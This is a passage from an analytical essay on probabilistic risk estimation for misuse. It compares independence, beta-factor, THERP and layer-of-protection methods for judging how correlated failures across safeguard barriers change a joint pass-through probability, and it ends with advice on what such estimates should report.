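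The model's main weakness is its assumption that a shared cause affects either every barrier or none. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, the documentation for a reliability program, explains that the model ignores every combination except single failures and the failure of the whole group. In misuse, a shared cause is more likely to affect only some of the barriers. Suppose the shared database affects screening and detection but not acquisition or execution. The pair then fails together with probability 0.01 + 0.09², or 0.0181, and the whole chain with probability 0.00018, less than twice the independent estimate. If the cause affected three barriers, the probability for the whole chain would be 0.0011. An analyst therefore needs to know how many barriers the cause affects before choosing β, because this number can change the result more than β does.

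Alpha-factor models, which PTC also describes, allow for partial links by using one figure for two components failing together, another for three, and so on. The nuclear industry estimates these figures from records of failures at many plants. No comparable records exist for misuse, so an analyst would have to guess three numbers instead of one.

The model also treats barriers as if they were identical components. If execution lets through 1% of attempts and the other barriers let through 10%, a β of 10% implies that the shared cause has a probability of 0.001 at execution and 0.01 elsewhere, but a single event can't have two probabilities. The analyst should instead estimate the probability of the shared cause directly. It can't be greater than the pass-through probability of the hardest barrier the cause affects.

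### The dependence levels in the nuclear handbook

In Swain and Guttmann's own model, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the analyst only has to choose one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the probability that a task fails given that the previous task failed. The formulas apply directly to barriers, with p as a barrier's stand-alone pass-through probability. In the running example, p is 0.1 and the chain has one unconditional factor and three conditional ones.

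| Level of dependence | Formula for the conditional probability | Value when p = 0.1 | Joint probability for four barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0003 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.0012 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.017 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five equations as one formula. The conditional probability is a + (1 − a)p, which lies a fraction a of the way from p to 1. The value of a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete.

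To choose a level of dependence, Swain and Guttmann suggest considering how close two tasks are in time and place, whether their functions are related, and how similar the people doing them are. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should take the higher one. In their example, if somebody checking a tax return waits a day and does the sums again from scratch, the second set is practically independent of the first, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way both times. Similarly, a second official who looks at the same false document a week later may add little protection.

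These guidelines suit defenders' mistakes better than attackers' abilities. Screening and execution take place far apart, at different times, and serve unrelated functions, so the guidelines suggest zero or low dependence. But the same actor faces both, and in the mix of capable and ordinary actors that was enough to give a joint probability of 0.009, between the results for moderate and high dependence. No single level describes that mix, because the conditional pass-through probabilities were 0.325, 0.515 and 0.547, so *a* rises from 0.25 at the second barrier to almost 0.5 at the fourth. THERP can't represent this rise, because it conditions each task only on the one before. Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that this is not entirely valid, but think greater precision is pointless while the basic figures are so uncertain.

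They chose the fractions because the results looked believable. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave unrealistically low joint probabilities, and a scale with steps of roughly a quarter because the jump from zero to low dependence seemed too large. They called the final values interim, but Yang and Park report that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from records of student operators running a simulated reactor start-up. For eight pairs of actions, the values ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. This is weak evidence for using higher levels, because each pair had only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and a pair with none would have given a value of zero. Yang and Park also assumed that an operator unaffected by earlier mistakes would fail 0.1% of the time. In one pair, students failed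 the second action in 53% of the trials in which they had failed the first, which gave a value of 53%. But they failed the second action in a third of all trials, and using that rate as the baseline instead would give a value of 30%. Yang and Park avoided the observed rate because it already includes the effects of earlier mistakes.

When barriers have different probabilities, the order of the calculation can change the result. Swain and Guttmann give an example of two highly dependent tasks with basic error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The joint probability is 0.005 if the likelier error comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. Their basic probabilities describe each task in isolation, so dependence can raise the overall probability of the second error above 0.001. In a misuse estimate, however, the figure for each barrier is usually an average over all attempts. If only 0.1% of attempts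 get past execution, 0.5% can't get past both acquisition and execution. Starting the calculation with the hardest barrier avoids this contradiction, because the result can't exceed the probability of getting past that barrier.

THERP also covers only positive dependence. Swain and Guttmann justify this by saying that people in nuclear plants normally cooperate, so negative dependence, where one failure makes another less likely, is rare. That reasoning does not apply to an attacker with a limited budget, and no THERP level can represent negative dependence.

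### Measuring two barriers, or all of them

Measuring even one pair of barriers together limits the joint probability without any model of the rest. The joint probability can't exceed the probability of getting past that pair, just as it can't exceed that of any single barrier. In the mix of capable and ordinary actors, 3.25% of attempts would get past both acquisition and screening. Knowing only that figure and the four averages is enough to lower the upper limit from 10%, the Fréchet bound, to 3.25%. If the pair were independent, the limit would be 1%. The joint probability can equal that limit even when every pair is independent, as in the earlier example where 100 attempts in 10,000 got past all four barriers.

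The pair of barriers that fails together least often gives the lowest limit. In the earlier example, only 0.19% of the specialists' attempts would get past both screening and execution, so at most 0.19% would get through the whole chain. A pair that tends to fail together gives a weaker limit, but is more useful for judging how wrong the independent product is.

Testing two barriers together is much cheaper than testing the whole chain. If 3 of 300 participants got past both barriers, the analyst could be 95% confident that the true rate of getting past both was below about 2.6%. The same upper limit would apply to the whole chain, provided that the participants resembled the people who make real attempts. Students in a laboratory probably don't, so the trial should include some people with professional training.

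Testing the whole chain end to end requires no assumption about dependence, but it is much better at ruling out strong dependence than at confirming independence. In 1,000 attempts at the running example's chain, the expected number of successes is 0.1 if the barriers are independent, about ten if the four barriers have a 10% shared cause, and about 17 under high THERP dependence. If all 1,000 attempts failed, both dependent estimates would be almost impossible to defend, but the result would show only that the true rate was probably below 0.3%, a limit 30 times the independent estimate.

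Testing the whole chain is practical for AI systems in computer security, as the 32-step simulated attack showed. Tests with people can cover only a harmless imitation of the chain and usually leave out detection, but the analyst can still use the measured part as it stands. If a test covers acquisition, screening and execution together, the analyst has to estimate only the chance that those who got that far escape detection, which takes one judgement about dependence instead of three. The test may be out of date within months, though, if a new AI system changes what the participants can do.

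### The results side by side

| Method | Input used for the running example | Joint probability | Multiple of the independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10% at each barrier | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Conditional elicitation | 10%, 30%, 50% and 60% | 0.009 | 90 |
| Groups by skill and AI access | Four groups | 0.0021 | 21 |
| Beta-factor model | β = 10% | 0.0101 | 101 |
| THERP, low dependence | a = 1/20 | 0.0003 | 3 |
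| THERP, moderate dependence | a = 1/7 | 0.0012 | 12 |
| THERP, high dependence | a = 1/2 | 0.017 | 166 |
| THERP, complete dependence | a = 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit from one pair | Pair measured at 1% | At most 0.01 | At most 100 |
| End-to-end test | No success in 1,000 attempts | Probably below 0.003 | Probably below 30 |

The differences between the rows come mostly from the invented inputs, so the table doesn't show that one method gives higher answers than another. Splitting would have given 0.009 with other groups, and the beta-factor model would have given 0.0011 with β at 1%. The methods differ more in the kind of evidence they can use. Trials and case records can inform each group's share and chances, and a survey of shared systems can inform β, while the choice of a THERP level rests on general impressions.

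For a population of varied attackers, splitting by group is therefore the best starting point, because someone could in principle check every input. The beta-factor model is a useful second step for causes of failure unrelated to the attacker. THERP is most useful as a quick test of whether a conclusion still holds under slight dependence. An estimate is unsafe to rely on if it becomes unacceptable at THERP's low dependence level, which only triples the estimate in the running example.

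### When a safeguard counts as a separate layer

Chemical engineers accept multiplying probabilities but restrict which ones they multiply. In layer of protection analysis, they take the yearly frequency of an event that could lead to an accident and multiply it by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. They then compare the result with the risk the company is willing to accept. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces the method's popularity to a 2001 book from its process safety centre.

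Only independent protection layers count in the product. According to Primatech, a safety consultancy, such a layer must at least be effective against the particular accident, independent, and auditable, meaning that somebody can check that it works. GE Digital's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a software manual, requires a layer to be independent both of other safeguards and of the event that starts the sequence. For example, an alarm and an automatic shut-off that rely on the same sensor would count as one layer. A safeguard can qualify for one scenario and not for another, and Primatech says that mistakes about this are common.

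In a misuse estimate, the starting event is someone's decision to make an attempt, and it includes that person's skill and resources. Execution fails the test because it can't be independent of who the actor is. A hard technical task protects the public only to the extent that the actor lacks skill. Nobody maintains this barrier either, and AI systems may make the task easier without anyone deciding to remove a safeguard. Acquisition also depends on who the actor is, and so fails the test, whenever the actor could be an insider. If acquisition is difficult mainly because of suppliers' checks, it is also the same layer as screening.

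Screening is the best candidate for a layer that can be counted separately. A supplier can test it by placing trial orders and counting how many its staff stop, and those staff and their records can be separate from those of the other layers. Screening would qualify in a scenario about outsiders with no legitimate reason to buy, but not in one about insiders. Detection might qualify if the police have their own sources of information. If they rely mostly on reports from suppliers, they lose their main warning when an attempt gets past screening, so the two should count as one layer. Detection is also hard to audit, because the plots the police miss leave no record of a failure.

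A strict analyst would therefore give credit for at most two of the four barriers, and would account for acquisition and execution in the starting frequency by counting only attempts from people who can get past both. The pass rates for screening and detection must then be the rates for those people. In the mix of capable and ordinary actors, 325 attempts in 10,000 would get past acquisition and execution, and 93% of these come from capable actors. Multiplying by 10% for screening and 10% for detection would give about 3 successes in 10,000 attempts. The true figure is about 92, because 28% of this smaller group would get past both layers. Separate staff and sensors are enough to make layers independent in a chemical plant, but not against misuse, because people who get past one barrier are more likely to get past the next.

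### Is a guess about dependence better than none?

One objection to these methods is that the extra inputs are guesses too. Nobody knows β for misuse barriers, experts can't observe the people they are asked to imagine, and THERP's fractions have no documented basis despite decades of use. An analyst who is free to choose these inputs can produce any joint probability from 0 to 0.1 in the running example. The analyst can exaggerate the risk by assuming high dependence as easily as they can understate it by listing more barriers.

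The usual reply is that assuming independence is also a guess, because leaving β out of the formula has the same effect as setting it to zero. Zero is an unusually precise value for something nobody has measured, and an unlikely one. Littlewood and Strigini say that claims of independent failure are hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct, and Swain and Guttmann regard complete independence between human actions as unusual.

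This reply shows that everyone has to guess, but a particular guess could still be bad. Littlewood and Strigini offer a better defence of rough probabilities in general. A model with uncertain inputs can still support conclusions that hold over a wide range of their values, and it sets out an expert's reasoning so that others can criticize it. For example, if β is anywhere between 1% and 20%, the joint probability in the running example is between 0.0011 and 0.02. An analyst who can't narrow that range can still conclude that the independent estimate is at least ten times too low, and that removing the shared cause would reduce the joint probability more than adding a barrier would.

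The objection does justify requiring analysts to name a mechanism for each departure from independence, such as a database that two organizations share or a skill that helps with two tasks, and to say what evidence would change the figure. Analysts who assume independence should likewise have to explain why a capable actor would have no advantage at the second barrier after passing the first.

Nuclear analysts have sometimes avoided the details by setting a floor, a value that replaces any lower joint probability of human error. A report by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, found no consensus on how to choose these values and proposed some of its own. A floor of 1 in 1,000 in the running example would raise the estimate tenfold and protect against the worst overconfidence. But it would also hide the effect of improvements, because the estimate would stay at the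 floor when a defence got better.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a joint probability without knowing what each factor is conditional on. An estimate should give the exact question behind each figure, including which barriers the imagined actor has already passed and whether the figure covers all attempts or only those that reached the barrier in question. It should also list the groups of actors, with each group's share of attempts and its chance of passing each barrier. If the result covers only one group, such as outsiders with AI access, the estimate should say so next to the number.

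The range should come from changing the assumptions about dependence as well as the individual probabilities. For the four groups above, the central estimate was 0.0021, and skilled actors accounted for 95% of it. If every actor had to get past all four barriers on one budget, as in the key search described earlier, the estimate would be 24 times lower, or about 0.00009. If 1 attempt in 100 had an advantage that worked at every barrier, the estimate would be at least 0.01. The range from 0.00009 to 0.01 is wide, but each end follows from a stated assumption. The low end is close to the independent estimate of 0.0001 only because two opposite kinds of dependence happen to cancel out.

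Finally, an estimate should list the pairs of barriers whose relationship could change the answer most. If two barriers overlap completely, the probability of passing both is higher than the product of their pass-through probabilities by a factor of one divided by the pass-through probability of the easier barrier. Suppose that acquisition lets through 50% of attempts, screening 2%, execution 5% and detection 60%. Overlap between acquisition and detection could raise the estimate by a factor of at most 1.7, but overlap between screening and execution could raise it by a factor of 20. In this case, a trial that follows the same people through screening and execution would be more useful than further work on the other two barriers.
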